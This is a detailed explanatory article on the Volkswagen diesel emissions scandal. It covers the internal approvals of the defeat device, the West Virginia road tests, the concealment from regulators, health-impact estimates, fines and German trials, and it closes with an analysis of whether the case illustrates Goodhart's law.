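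The plea agreement instead attributes the design of the American software to Volkswagen's employees and to an unnamed engineering company in Berlin, half of which Volkswagen owned. The two accounts are compatible if Volkswagen specified what it wanted and Bosch wrote it, but the contracts between Bosch and its customers are not public. The researchers got their copies of Bosch's documents from tuning websites, so they could not be absolutely certain the copies were authentic. They also could not tell from the code who asked for the function or what Bosch's engineers knew about how Volkswagen would use it.

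## Who approved the software inside Volkswagen, and why

Contag and colleagues could not tell from the code who had asked for the test detection. Much of the answer is in Volkswagen's admissions. When the company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it agreed to a Statement of Facts with the Department of Justice and promised not to contradict it. The statement names no individuals. The people it calls "supervisors" were senior employees below the Management Board, the group of executives who ran Volkswagen. Both sides had to accept every sentence, so the statement is very good evidence for what it contains. It doesn't mention the board, but that doesn't prove the board knew nothing.

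### A sales plan that needed a diesel

In 2005 Volkswagen decided to promote diesels in the United States on a large scale, while Toyota and General Motors were investing in hybrids. Volkswagen sold fewer than 240,000 cars there in 2006, only about 35,000 of them diesels, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019), a lawsuit by the American securities regulator. When US emissions limits became stricter in 2007, Volkswagen had to withdraw its diesels from the American market.

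Volkswagen called its project for a new diesel US'07, and later admitted that selling diesels in America was an important strategic goal. In 2006, the supervisors in charge realised that they could not design an engine that would both meet the NOx limit and sell, and they turned to Audi's software. They could instead have dropped the project, delayed it or accepted a more expensive and less convenient car.

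### The objections of 2006

On 17 May 2006, a Volkswagen engineer emailed colleagues about Audi's "acoustic function", which was active nearly all the time under the settings then planned for US'07. The engineer called the function "pure" cycle-beating and warned that Volkswagen could not possibly use it "like this". The engineer may have objected to cheating itself, or only to a version too blatant to defend.

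Throughout 2006 a supervisor in engine development authorised using the software, although some employees doubted that it was proper. That autumn, lower-level engineers, supported by their own supervisors, took their objections to the head of the department. Around November they explained the software's purpose and design at a meeting. The head of the department decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

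Meanwhile, employees were learning what American law prohibited. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Complaint for Civil Penalties*, a lawsuit based largely on Volkswagen's internal documents, describes a meeting in October 2006 at which California officials repeatedly asked for details of any device that altered the emission controls. In November, a manager in Volkswagen's American emissions office sent managers at Volkswagen and Audi an example of a defeat device, an exhaust recirculation system that worked adequately only under test conditions. Volkswagen went on to build something close to this. These are allegations, but the complaint quotes dated emails, and they make it hard to believe that the people involved misunderstood the rules.

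Work on the software continued during these discussions. IAV, a Berlin engineering company that Volkswagen half owned, admitted in its *Plea Agreement* with the Justice Department that a Volkswagen employee had asked one of its engineers for help in November 2006. On 10 November, IAV prepared the documentation for a change that would turn the acoustic function into the defeat device.

### Two meetings in autumn 2007

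In February 2007, engineers from Volkswagen and IAV spent two days on the engine's technical problems and discussed whether they could still produce one that complied with American limits. Disagreements within the team responsible for meeting those limits continued, culminating in a contentious meeting on 5 October. The new head of engine development authorised the team to proceed despite knowing that the cars could pass the tests only with the software.

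The SEC alleged that a month later, engineers told the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, and other members of the Volkswagen brand's board that the cars had two modes, one of which produced higher emissions. According to the SEC, Jens Hadler, the head of engine development, argued against putting the cars on the road without better exhaust hardware and adjusted software. He was concerned that the emissions broke American law and that their discovery could damage Volkswagen's reputation. His proposal led to a dispute because the changes would have cost much more and delayed production, and the board members did not approve them.

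Transport Topics reported that Volkswagen called the lawsuit "legally and factually flawed" and the claims about Winterkorn unproven. The SEC (2024) later announced that a Volkswagen finance subsidiary had settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and that the agency had dismissed its claims against Volkswagen and Winterkorn. The lawsuit therefore ended without a ruling on what Winterkorn heard in that meeting.

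Volkswagen admitted that an unnamed supervisor had approved the project in October, and Hadler held the same post as that supervisor. If both accounts are accurate, the same person approved the cheating and then asked the board for the means to avoid it.

### A destroyed document and another approval

In July 2012, engineers told two supervisors separately that they suspected the software was causing parts to fail in customers' cars. One was the latest head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, and the other worked in quality management and product safety. The engineers used a document that showed how the software worked, and both supervisors understood what it meant. Each told the engineers to destroy the document.

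The engineers then proposed the steering-wheel check. Some employees again raised concerns and asked for someone more senior to decide. In April 2013 the same head of engine development, who by then held that role for the whole company, authorised the check.

Three heads of the department had now approved the software, but they faced different choices. In 2006, honesty would have meant delaying or abandoning a product. By 2013, it would have meant admitting that Volkswagen had sold illegal cars for more than four years, so even someone who would never have started the cheating might have hesitated to end it.

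### What the passing result was worth

A passing result was worth a great deal to Volkswagen. According to the SEC, its annual diesel sales in the United States rose from about 43,000 in 2009 to more than 111,000 in 2013. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, counted more than 550,000 diesels sold or leased between late 2008 and late 2015, at an average price of about $28,000. The total, more than $15 billion, overstates Volkswagen's gain because the cars cost money to build and some buyers would have bought a petrol Volkswagen instead.

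The software also let Volkswagen avoid changes to the cars that buyers would have noticed. The Maryland Department of the Environment says the company considered urea injection for its first 2.0-litre engine. The available technology would have required a licence from Mercedes-Benz, a competitor, and room for a urea tank in a car as small as the Jetta. In 2006 Volkswagen chose the simpler NOx trap, which it could develop itself. The software then limited the trap's drawbacks on the road.

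Audi reduced the urea dose on the road in its larger engine to save boot space and reduce refills. An American rule tied urea refills to service visits, and Audi wanted 10,000 miles between services. Some competitors had intervals of 7,500 or 5,000 miles, so Audi could have asked its customers to come in more often. Volkswagen's engineers also ran short of tank space when designing the model-year 2012 Passat, and they halved the dose outside the test.

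In 2014, Volkswagen estimated that with more honest settings, its newest 2.0-litre cars would inject 1.5 litres of urea per 1,000 miles instead of 0.8. They would use 15 litres between services instead of 8, and a fifth of owners would run out before their next service. The cars could still emit up to twice the permitted NOx.

Drivers notice how much fuel a car uses, how much luggage it holds and how often it needs a refill, but they can't see how much NOx it emits. NOx control was therefore the one thing Volkswagen could give up without customers noticing.

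### "Clean diesel"

Customers could be willing to pay for a car that emitted less NOx even if they could not measure it. Fortune reported that internal documents cited in New York's lawsuit refer to promoting "clean diesel" as a rival to the Toyota Prius as early as 2007. In November 2007, six weeks after approving the use of the software, the head of engine development sent colleagues photographs with the governor of California from an event that promoted the new cars as "green diesel".

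A mailer for the 2009 Jetta said "Hybrids? They're so last year", according to KSL's *FTC sues VW over false 'Clean Diesel' advertising claims*. Volkswagen made more specific claims in other advertisements, including some during the Super Bowl, saying that its diesels cut NOx by up to 90 per cent and were "50-state compliant". Consumer Reports also quotes a claim that Audi's diesels "meet the strictest EPA standards in the U.S."

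Volkswagen cited a government standard, which made these claims sound like more than a carmaker's praise of its own cars. The government had certified the cars, but it based the certification on test results and descriptions that Volkswagen supplied. The advertisements did not indicate that buyers were therefore still relying on Volkswagen's word.

The engineer James Liang, who helped build the software, admitted that he and his co-conspirators knew the advertising was false, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty for His Role in Conspiracy*. The New Jersey Attorney General's office alleged that Volkswagen used the deception to charge "inflated purchase prices". If so, some customers paid extra for low emissions that the software kept the cars from achieving on the road.

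### Was it a few engineers?

In October 2015 Michael Horn, who ran Volkswagen's American business, suggested to Congress that "a couple of software engineers" were responsible. There is a little evidence for this. Engineers designed the software, and knowledge of it was restricted in places. In 2008, for example, a manager at IAV told employees to send all of Volkswagen's requests about the defeat device through him.

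Managers made the important decisions, and some engineers objected. Volkswagen admitted that successive heads of engine development approved the software, one of whom later supervised about 10,000 employees. By the time of its guilty plea, the company had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three others, though some of the six had only failed to supervise the people involved. The Maryland Department of the Environment alleges that dozens of executives and senior managers discussed the defeat devices. In 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and sentenced Hadler to four and a half years in prison (Bloomberg Law, *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal*, 2025).

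A narrower version of Horn's claim, that no one on the Management Board was involved in the cheating, is harder to dismiss. The Statement of Facts is consistent with it, and the SEC never had to prove its account of the 2007 meeting.

### Were employees afraid of their superiors?

Winterkorn had a reputation as a demanding manager who cared about every technical detail. In Volkswagen's 2010 annual report, he discussed developers who say a solution is impossible for technical, financial or timing reasons. "I am able to challenge them," he said. "And everyone knows that." An engineer who read this might well have been reluctant to report that a clean and affordable diesel was impossible. The Maryland Department of the Environment also mentions a production deadline that management had imposed by late 2006.

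Yet employees did speak up, objecting in 2006, arguing in October 2007 and raising concerns again before the 2013 approval. If the SEC's account is right, Hadler even disagreed with the chief executive in person. The timing also weakens an explanation that centres on Winterkorn, because he became chief executive in January 2007, after the decision to go ahead. His plan to make Volkswagen the world's largest carmaker by 2018 came later still. But he was already on the Management Board as head of research and development, so he could have influenced the atmosphere earlier.

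Fear may better explain why employees went on to build, test and improve the software after their superiors overruled their objections. But Volkswagen's admissions don't mention any threats, and the employees could also have complied out of loyalty or resignation.

### Was the target out of reach?

Liang and Volkswagen described the original problem differently. Liang admitted that the team had realised it could not design a diesel that met the American standards. Volkswagen admitted only that its supervisors could not design one that met them and also sold well. Liang's account suggests that the engineers had an impossible task, like Wells Fargo's employees with their unrealistic sales goals, while Volkswagen's implies that they could have met the standards at the expense of sales.

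Most of the evidence favours Volkswagen's version. Urea injection was available, but it required a licence, a tank and more frequent refills. Audi could have shortened its service intervals. Hadler allegedly asked for better hardware, and the board members objected to its cost and the delay. Volkswagen could not build a car that met the NOx limit as well as its targets for price, fuel economy, convenience and launch date. It had to miss at least one of these, and the NOx limit was the only one that software could make the car appear to meet.

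The supervisors realised in 2006 that the engine would fail an honest test, and colleagues discussed this in meetings for more than a year. They apparently found it easier to admit the problem to one another than to give up the plan to sell the engine.

### Was it a habit that spread from Audi?

Audi's software gave Volkswagen's engineers a working example to copy, and the practice spread further within the group. The Maryland Department of the Environment alleges that in 2011, when Porsche wanted Audi's diesel engine for its Cayenne, Audi's staff explained that the tank was small and how they dosed urea as a result, and Porsche still took the engine.

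People at IAV and Volkswagen called the software "switch logic", "emissions-tight mode" or "cycle beating". Bland technical names may have made it easier to treat the work as ordinary engineering. IAV also had little reason to refuse, since Volkswagen owned half of it and was its largest customer.

However, the engineer who described Audi's software in May 2006 immediately recognised it as cycle-beating, so employees had not become too used to the practice to notice what it was. Audi's example explains how Volkswagen could cheat so quickly and cheaply, but not why its managers overruled people who told them it was wrong.

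### Did Volkswagen expect a small fine?

In February 2016, defending itself against shareholders in a European court, Volkswagen argued that American fines had seemed to pose "only a moderate cost risk". The law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, more than the cars' average price, but in practice carmakers had paid far less. The highest fine Volkswagen cited was $100 million for Hyundai and Kia in 2014, or about $91 for each of roughly 1.1 million cars.

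Volkswagen calculated that a fine of $100 per car would come to about $50 million in its case. The $100 is less than half of one per cent of the average price of its diesels. If managers had expected such a fine, cheating would have looked profitable even if they had been certain of being caught.

Volkswagen had a reason to make this argument in 2016, however, because it could more easily justify not having warned its investors if a fine had seemed likely to be small. The Hyundai and Kia fine also came after all the approvals from 2006 to 2013, so it can't have influenced them. Smaller fines from the 1990s could have, including the $11 million that General Motors paid over its Cadillacs. But the instruction not to get caught suggests that the head of engine development was counting on avoiding detection rather than on a small fine. Road tests by regulators might have deterred Volkswagen more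 than the threat of higher fines.

### The conditions for a dangerous target

All five conditions that make a target dangerous applied to the NOx test. The stakes were high, because a car that failed could not go on sale. The test did not measure emissions on the road, and reducing them competed with fuel economy and convenience. Gaming the test cost less than reducing emissions, especially once Audi had done much of the development. The test cycle was public. Volkswagen also supplied its own test results and described its own emission controls, so regulators depended on the company to disclose the software.

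Any carmaker that wanted to sell diesels in America faced similar conditions. Those conditions help explain why cheating was tempting, but whether Volkswagen cheated still depended on how managers responded when their staff objected.

Bonuses could have influenced those managers, and Winterkorn earned about €15.8 million in 2014, but the Statement of Facts doesn't mention bonuses. The case also differs from the standard model, in which a worker games a measure at the employer's expense, because Volkswagen admitted that its employees had acted at least partly for the company's benefit. Passing the emissions tests gave Volkswagen permission to sell cars, and a manager responsible for launching the engine had reason to want that permission even on a fixed salary.

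In 2006, 2007 and 2013, the head of engine development decided whether to use the software, while also being responsible for delivering an engine that Volkswagen could sell. That dual role helps explain why the objections failed. An independent reviewer might have decided differently, but independence alone would not have been enough. In 2012 the engineers also took the problem to a supervisor in quality management and product safety, who also told them to destroy the document.

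## Exposure, health damage and the court cases

Laboratories that tested Volkswagen's diesels by the official method got low readings because the cars' software detected that method. The cheating was discovered after university engineers measured the exhaust while driving the cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen employees knew about those results by March 2014, but regulators needed another 17 months to get the explanation from the company.

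### The West Virginia road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out what diesel cars emitted in typical American driving. The university's emissions centre had developed the first mobile system for measuring diesel exhaust, built for heavy-duty engines, in the late 1990s, according to the university's news service, WVU Today. A portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) analyses gas from the tailpipe while somebody drives the car. By the time of the car tests, a PEMS was about the size of two shoe boxes, plus a battery or small generator.

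In 2013 the engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap, and a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, both with urea injection. All three cars were certified to the same American limit of 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, about 0.043 grams per kilometre. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, report that they first scanned each car's computer for fault codes and found none.

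They drove the cars over five routes in California. One followed motorways between downtown Los Angeles and Ontario, a city to the east. Three went through the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and the last went from Ontario up towards Mount Baldy and back. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State.

CARB, California's regulator, tested the two Volkswagens on a dynamometer in its own laboratory.

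| Car | NOx equipment | Laboratory result on FTP-75, grams per km | Road result, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetta | trap | 0.022 | 15 to 35 |
| Passat | urea injection | 0.016 | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | urea injection | not tested | at or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain route |

On the dynamometer, the Jetta emitted about half the permitted NOx and the Passat just over a third, which ruled out the simplest explanation, that both cars were broken. The engineers also began every road test with the engine warm, which should have lowered NOx relative to the laboratory test, because FTP-75 includes a cold start and a car normally emits more NOx after one.

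The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the American limit on most of the same roads. The Passat averaged six times the limit on the long trip, but it stayed below the limit on level stretches with the cruise control set to 120 kilometres per hour, so its equipment could work outside a laboratory.

None of this proved that anyone had cheated. The Jetta emitted 19 to 90 per cent more NOx while it was burning soot out of its particulate filter. Thompson and colleagues suspected that the engine was not running on a fuel-rich mixture often enough during this process to clear the NOx trap. They accused nobody, and they warned that three cars, which differed in technology or maker, did not support general conclusions.

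### Why the published multiples differ

News reports and official documents variously describe the Volkswagens as emitting 5 to 20, 15 to 35 or up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The first range is for the Passat and the second is for the Jetta, with its less effective trap. The ends of each range are averages over whole routes, so the cars could emit more than that for short periods.

The figure of 40 is a maximum that the EPA used for the 2.0-litre cars as a group. The Statement of Facts that Volkswagen agreed with the Department of Justice attributes "up to approximately 40" to the West Virginia study itself, a little above the route averages in the study's summary. Elsewhere in the document, Volkswagen admits to emissions "sometimes 35 times higher" than the standard. The difference between 35 and 40 is small compared with the difference between routes, and neither figure applies to every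 car on every trip.

Comparing road emissions with the limit also understates how much the software changed the cars' behaviour, because both cars were well below the limit in the laboratory. The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory, and the Passat roughly 14 to 54 times as much.

### Seventeen months of false explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014, about two months before the engineers finished their report. Volkswagen later admitted in the Statement of Facts that its engineers then formed a task force to prepare answers for American regulators, and that three supervisors decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. Two of the three had told engineers in 2012 to destroy a document about the software.

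On 28 April 2014 the task force briefed one of those two, who worked in quality management and product safety, on what discovery could cost the company. The presentation covered the fines for each car, which the Statement of Facts calls "substantial". By that spring, at least, some employees had calculated that the fines could be large, which weakens Volkswagen's later argument that American fines had seemed to be only a moderate risk.

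CARB, working with the EPA, asked increasingly detailed questions and ran more tests of its own. At a meeting on 1 October 2014, Volkswagen employees blamed the discrepancy on driving patterns and technical problems. Through the rest of 2014 and the first half of 2015, the company offered regulators new software, new hardware and new explanations without disclosing the real cause.

The regulators could put pressure on Volkswagen without understanding the software, because the company could not sell a new model without their certificates. They threatened to withhold certification from the 2016 cars. In late July 2015, supervisors in Germany asked for a briefing. On 5 August, two Volkswagen employees met a CARB official in Michigan and again said nothing about the defeat device.

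CARB met Volkswagen again on 19 August in El Monte, California. The day before, Volkswagen supervisors had approved a script for the meeting that continued the concealment, in the hope of getting the 2016 models approved. One employee disobeyed and told the regulators that some of the 2.0-litre cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer than on the road, which no one from Volkswagen had told them before.

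On 3 September the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand formally admitted to CARB and the EPA that the cars had a defeat device, but gave the false impression that he had not known about it earlier. The EPA issued its public notice of violation on 18 September.

Audi's employees kept up the deception longer. In January 2015 CARB had refused to certify the 2016 models with the 3.0-litre engine until Audi confirmed that they did not share the smaller engine's problem. Audi's employees falsely said in a presentation on 24 March that they did not, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

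On 2 November, the EPA extended its accusations to the 3.0-litre cars, and Volkswagen publicly denied having installed any forbidden software in them. Audi's representatives conceded on 19 November that the cars contained three undisclosed devices, one of which met the legal definition of a defeat device. In July 2016, they conceded that parts of two of the devices met that definition.

### The deleted documents

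As Volkswagen prepared to confess, its American lawyers drafted a litigation hold, an instruction to keep every document that might matter in a coming legal case. They sent the text to an in-house lawyer at the German headquarters on 26 August 2015. He told his staff on 31 August that the hold would go out at headquarters the next day.

This gave people at headquarters a chance to act first. Several employees took remarks by the in-house lawyer as a suggestion to destroy material. Employees at Volkswagen and Audi then deleted thousands of documents, and some asked their contacts at IAV, the engineering company in Berlin, to destroy sensitive files as well. Volkswagen admitted that the employees did this to protect the company and themselves.

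Volkswagen later reported the deletions to prosecutors and forensically recovered a large part of the files. Much of what outsiders know about the approvals of 2006 and 2007 comes from the company's internal documents, so they could have known far less about the scandal if the deleted files had stayed lost.

### Estimates of the damage to health

NOx irritates the lungs, but most of the estimated deaths come from the fine particles and ozone it helps to form in the atmosphere. These can drift far from the road and raise the risk of dying from heart and lung disease. Researchers cannot attribute any particular death to a Volkswagen, so they can only estimate how many more people died early than would have if the cars had met the limit.

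Steven Barrett and colleagues made the best-known American estimate in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (2015). They estimated the excess NOx per kilometre from the available road measurements and multiplied it by the distance driven by about 482,000 cars with the 2.0-litre engine. They then used an atmospheric model to calculate the extra particles and ozone that people breathed in each part of the country, and applied published estimates of how the death rate rises with exposure.

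The study estimated that the emissions of 2008 to 2015 caused 59 early deaths, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 150, and valued these deaths at about $450 million. It also estimated that bringing every car into compliance by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 further early deaths, compared with leaving the cars as they were.

The interval is wide because each step of the calculation adds uncertainty, from the road tests of a small number of cars to the death rates taken from studies of other pollution. The estimate of 59 deaths is therefore compatible with a dozen deaths or well over a hundred, but not with thousands.

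Europe had far more of these cars. Guillaume Chossière and colleagues used a similar method in *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles in Germany* (2017). They considered only the 2.6 million affected cars sold in Germany, and estimated that the excess emissions from 2008 to 2015 caused about 1,200 early deaths across Europe, or 13,000 lost years of life. About 60 per cent of the harm occurred outside Germany, because the pollution crossed borders. The total for all affected cars in Europe must be higher, since most were in other countries.

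The German cars emitted 0.85 grams of NOx per kilometre on average. That was nearly five times the European limit of 0.18 and about 20 times the American limit. The European multiple sounds much milder than the American ones because the European limit was about four times as high.

On these estimates, one person died early for roughly every 8,000 cars in the United States and every 2,200 in Germany. Europe's denser population probably explains part of the gap, since more people breathe the pollution from each car. The two studies also used different models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

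In *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health* (2022), Diane Alexander and Hannes Schwandt used records of every registered vehicle in the United States to see where the cheating diesels had gone, and compared this with the health of babies and children in those places, rather than modelling the atmosphere. Where the cheating raised car exhaust by 10 per cent, the rate of low birth weight rose by 1.9 per cent and acute asthma attacks among children rose by 8 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 8 in every 100 babies had a low birth weight beforehand, about 8.15 would afterwards.

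The secrecy of the cheating helped this study, because buyers believed the cars were clean and families had no reason to avoid streets where neighbours drove them. But the cars did not spread at random. People who bought "clean diesels" may have lived in places where health was changing for other reasons, and a statistical comparison can only partly allow for that. The effects on children can't be added to the death estimates, which measure a different outcome, but they suggest that counting only early deaths leaves out a lot of the harm.

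### Fines, compensation and the total cost

Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. The criminal fine was $2.8 billion, much lower than the $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion that the sentencing guidelines alone would have suggested. The guidelines reached that range by multiplying the loss from the fraud by between two and four. Prosecutors put the loss at $8.5 billion, after halving their estimate to reflect the risk that each side would take in a contested hearing.

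Volkswagen got about 20 per cent off the bottom of the range for its cooperation, which left some $13.8 billion. It then received credit for the $11 billion it had already agreed to pay to customers and into a trust for reducing NOx pollution, which left a fine of about $2.8 billion. Volkswagen also paid $1.5 billion in civil penalties and accepted three years of probation under an outside monitor.

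The fine and civil penalties totaled about $7,350 for each of the roughly 585,000 cars, more than 70 times the $100 per car that Volkswagen had estimated from past cases.

German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion and Audi €800 million in 2018. In the United States, fines and compensation exceeded $20 billion, according to *VW-Dieselskandal* (Knauth, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025) puts the total cost to the company at more than €30 billion ($35 billion).

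Barrett and colleagues valued the early deaths up to 2015 at $450 million. The American payments were more than 40 times that amount, but most of the money compensated owners for buying cars that were not what Volkswagen had advertised. Most of the people who breathed the exhaust received nothing directly.

### Prison sentences in the United States

Two Volkswagen employees went to prison in the United States after pleading guilty. James Liang, an engineer who helped build the software, was sentenced to 40 months in August 2017. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's American emissions office and later helped mislead regulators, was sentenced to seven years that December.

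American prosecutors charged several others, including Winterkorn, in 2018. Those charges remain allegations. Most of the accused live in Germany, which does not extradite its own citizens to the United States, so German courts largely had to decide who else was guilty.

### The trials in Braunschweig

The court in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters, opened its first large fraud trial in September 2021. The trial ended in May 2025 with the convictions of Hadler and three other former managers. Two of the four received prison sentences and two received suspended ones. The convictions and sentences are provisional because the men, who regard themselves as scapegoats, have appealed, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* reported in November 2026. No date for a decision is in sight.

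Two more trials began in November 2025 and April 2026. The fourth was due to open on 2 November 2026 against three former managers, but one of them did not appear, citing his health, and the judge had to adjourn before the charges were read. Prosecutors accuse the three of helping to develop the defeat device or of failing to stop its further development. The case originally had eleven defendants, but prosecutors dropped the charges against the other eight in return for payments, which ended their cases without a finding of guilt.

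The fifth trial, which should be the last, opened on 24 November 2026, more than eleven years after the scandal broke. Prosecutors allege that the six defendants, former managers and employees, knew about the illegal software and failed to stop Volkswagen from making and selling more than nine million cars with it. idowa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026) reports that the court has set more than 150 hearing dates, the last in December 2028. Four trials are now running in Braunschweig.

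Winterkorn was a defendant in the first trial until the court separated his case because of his health. His own trial began in September 2024 and stopped after a few days, when he had an accident. He told the court that he bore no criminal responsibility. The court has since suspended the proceedings because he is not fit to stand trial, so no criminal court has decided what he knew, and it is unclear whether the proceedings will ever resume.

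### The settlements with Winterkorn and Stadler

Volkswagen also had claims against its former managers, because a German company can sue executives who neglect their duties. It settled most of these claims in 2021 for about €288 million. Insurers were to pay €270 million, Winterkorn €11.2 million, and Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, €4.1 million. In return, Volkswagen gave up further claims against them. A large majority of shareholders approved the package. In 2023 a court in Munich convicted Stadler of fraud, after he confessed, and gave him a suspended sentence.

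Groups representing small investors challenged the shareholders' approval, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely agreed with them in September 2025. It struck down the approval of the insurers' part because Volkswagen had not told shareholders beforehand that the deal also freed most other executives from liability. *D&O and Dieselgate* (2026), an account of the dispute by the law firm ADVANT Beiten, puts their number at about 170. The court sent the agreements with Winterkorn and Stadler back to a lower court in Celle.

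In October 2026 the Celle court declared the approval of Stadler's settlement invalid. *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (Knauth, 2026) puts the damage attributed to Stadler at about €300 million, so his €4.1 million share would have covered less than 1.5 per cent of it. Volkswagen had said that he could not afford more. The judges found that its answers to shareholders did not show how much of any claim his assets could have covered, so shareholders had voted without the figure they needed to judge the settlement. The company had also not made clear enough that the supervisory board, which negotiated the deal, might not have known this figure either.

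The ruling concerns what shareholders were entitled to know, not what Stadler did at Audi. It is not final. The court refused leave to appeal, but Volkswagen can ask the Federal Court of Justice to overturn that refusal. The company disagrees with the judgment and says it will keep defending the settlement.

Winterkorn's agreement is still before the Celle court, which separated it from Stadler's. In June 2026 Volkswagen asked its shareholders to confirm Winterkorn's agreement and to approve a revised deal with the insurers, worth €277.7 million. SdK, an investors' association that had brought the original challenge, sued again. It wants Volkswagen to establish and disclose what Winterkorn owns, because he agreed to pay €11.2 million but reportedly earned about €120 million during his time at the company.

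## Whether Volkswagen is a case of Goodhart's law or of fraud

American and German courts have treated Volkswagen's cheating as a crime, but it also fits the usual description of Goodhart's law. On one view, it is a textbook example because regulators made a laboratory result the condition for selling a car, and the result stopped reflecting what the car emitted on the road. A second view is that Volkswagen committed fraud, which can be understood without a theory of measurement. A third view treats the fraud as the extreme end of a range of behaviour that begins with lawfully tuning cars to the test.

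### What fraud doesn't explain

The fraud view is right about the facts. Volkswagen pleaded guilty and admitted that its managers had approved the software knowing what it was for. But the view also assumes that deception explains everything worth explaining. In favour of the fraud view, every carmaker in America faced the same NOx limit, and the BMW that the West Virginia engineers tested met it on most of their routes, so the target alone can't explain why Volkswagen cheated. Invoking Goodhart's law can also make a decision by particular managers sound like a natural process.

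Fraud doesn't fully explain the gap between laboratory and road emissions, however, because European diesels without cheating software also generally polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2011 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reported that diesels approved under the Euro 5 standard emitted an average of 0.62 grams of NOx per kilometre on the road, against a limit of 0.18.

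The next standard, Euro 6, lowered the NOx limit to 0.08 grams per kilometre. In *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars*, Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues (2014) combined road measurements of 15 recent diesels from six manufacturers, taken over 97 trips and more than 6,400 kilometres. They worked for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which had commissioned the West Virginia tests. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the Euro 6 limit. The best car just met the limit and the worst emitted 25 times as much, although both used urea injection. Much of the NOx came in bursts of a few seconds during ordinary driving, such as climbing a hill or speeding up on a slip road.

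The sample included the American cars from the West Virginia tests, two of which were Volkswagens with cheating software. Those two can't explain the result, because the average would still be more than four times the limit without the two worst of the 15 cars.

Seven times 0.08 is 0.56 grams per kilometre. Between the two studies, the limit fell by more than half, while emissions on the road fell by only about a tenth. The comparison is rough because the studies tested different cars on different routes, but it fits what one would expect if carmakers were improving the test result much more than the car.

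### Fuel ratings before and after they mattered

The textbook view also has a weak premise. It assumes that NOx test results tracked actual emissions until they became a target. But regulators introduced the tests to enforce limits, so there is hardly any period before the results mattered to use for comparison.

Fuel consumption does offer such a comparison. European carmakers had long used official laboratory tests for the fuel labels on new cars, but before 2007 no European policy depended directly on the results. That year the EU announced a demanding standard for carbon emissions, which laboratories calculate from the same test. Several countries also began to tax cars by their official emissions, mostly between 2008 and 2010. Reynaert and Sallee (2016), in *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, compared the official ratings with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers used over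 twelve years.

For cars released before the new policies, the gap between road and laboratory fuel consumption was small and fairly stable. It then grew quickly, exceeding 50 per cent for cars released in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the apparent improvement in fuel economy did not occur on the road.

This is better evidence for Goodhart's law than anything in the Volkswagen case, because the test stayed the same while the stakes rose. The gap was also similar for all carmakers, so a few dishonest firms can't explain it. Some of the gap may not come from gaming, since certain fuel-saving technologies could simply work better on a gentle test than in traffic. But that explanation would have to account for why the gap began to widen just as the policies arrived.

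### When buyers gain from a false rating

Reynaert and Sallee also asked who loses when a carmaker games the fuel test, and found that the buyers of the cars can come out ahead. In their model, a buyer looks at the full cost of a car:

- full cost = price + β × fuel consumption

Here β converts fuel consumption into money over the car's life. The buyer can't observe true consumption and sees only the official rating. The firm can lower the rating honestly, by making a better car, or push it below the truth by gaming. The buyer may partly see through the gaming:

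- believed consumption = true consumption − (1 − α) × understatement

If α is 1, gaming fools nobody, and if α is 0, buyers believe the rating completely. If α is one half and a car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres actually uses 6, the buyer will expect it to use 5.5.

Without any regulation, gaming can lead this buyer to choose the wrong car, and it lets the firm charge more because the car seems cheaper to run. In a simulation of the European car market, fully deceived buyers lost about €25 per car when fuel costs were understated by 5 per cent, mostly through the higher price.

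A regulation reverses the effect on price. If the law requires a 5 per cent improvement in fuel economy, an honest firm must spend money on better engineering and passes some of the cost on to buyers. A firm that games the test avoids much of that cost and can sell the car for less. Buyers still make mistakes, but they save about ten times as much as those mistakes cost them. In the simulation, their net gain was about €200 per car, compared with a market in which every firm complied honestly.

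The €200 leaves out the damage from the extra carbon dioxide. When Reynaert and Sallee include it, they find that buyers as a group would be better off if nobody gamed the test. But each buyer bears only a tiny part of the damage from their own car, so each would still prefer the cheaper car. This removes a check on the carmakers, because customers who benefit from gaming have little reason to punish it.

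The argument also applies to NOx, but the check is even weaker because extra NOx costs the driver nothing, whereas drivers pay for wasted fuel and eventually notice it. In the model's terms, β is close to zero, so a buyer who doesn't care about pollution loses nothing by believing a false NOx result. They may gain a cheaper car with a bigger boot and fewer refills. The exceptions are buyers who paid extra for a "clean diesel" and owners whose cars lost value after the scandal.

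Almost all the harm from NOx falls on people who had no part in the sale. Barrett and colleagues estimate the cost of early deaths in the United States up to 2015 at $450 million, or roughly $930 for each of the 482,000 cars, without counting asthma or later deaths. The €200 comes from a simulated fuel rule, so it doesn't measure what Volkswagen's buyers saved, but a similar saving on NOx equipment would have been far smaller than the damage.

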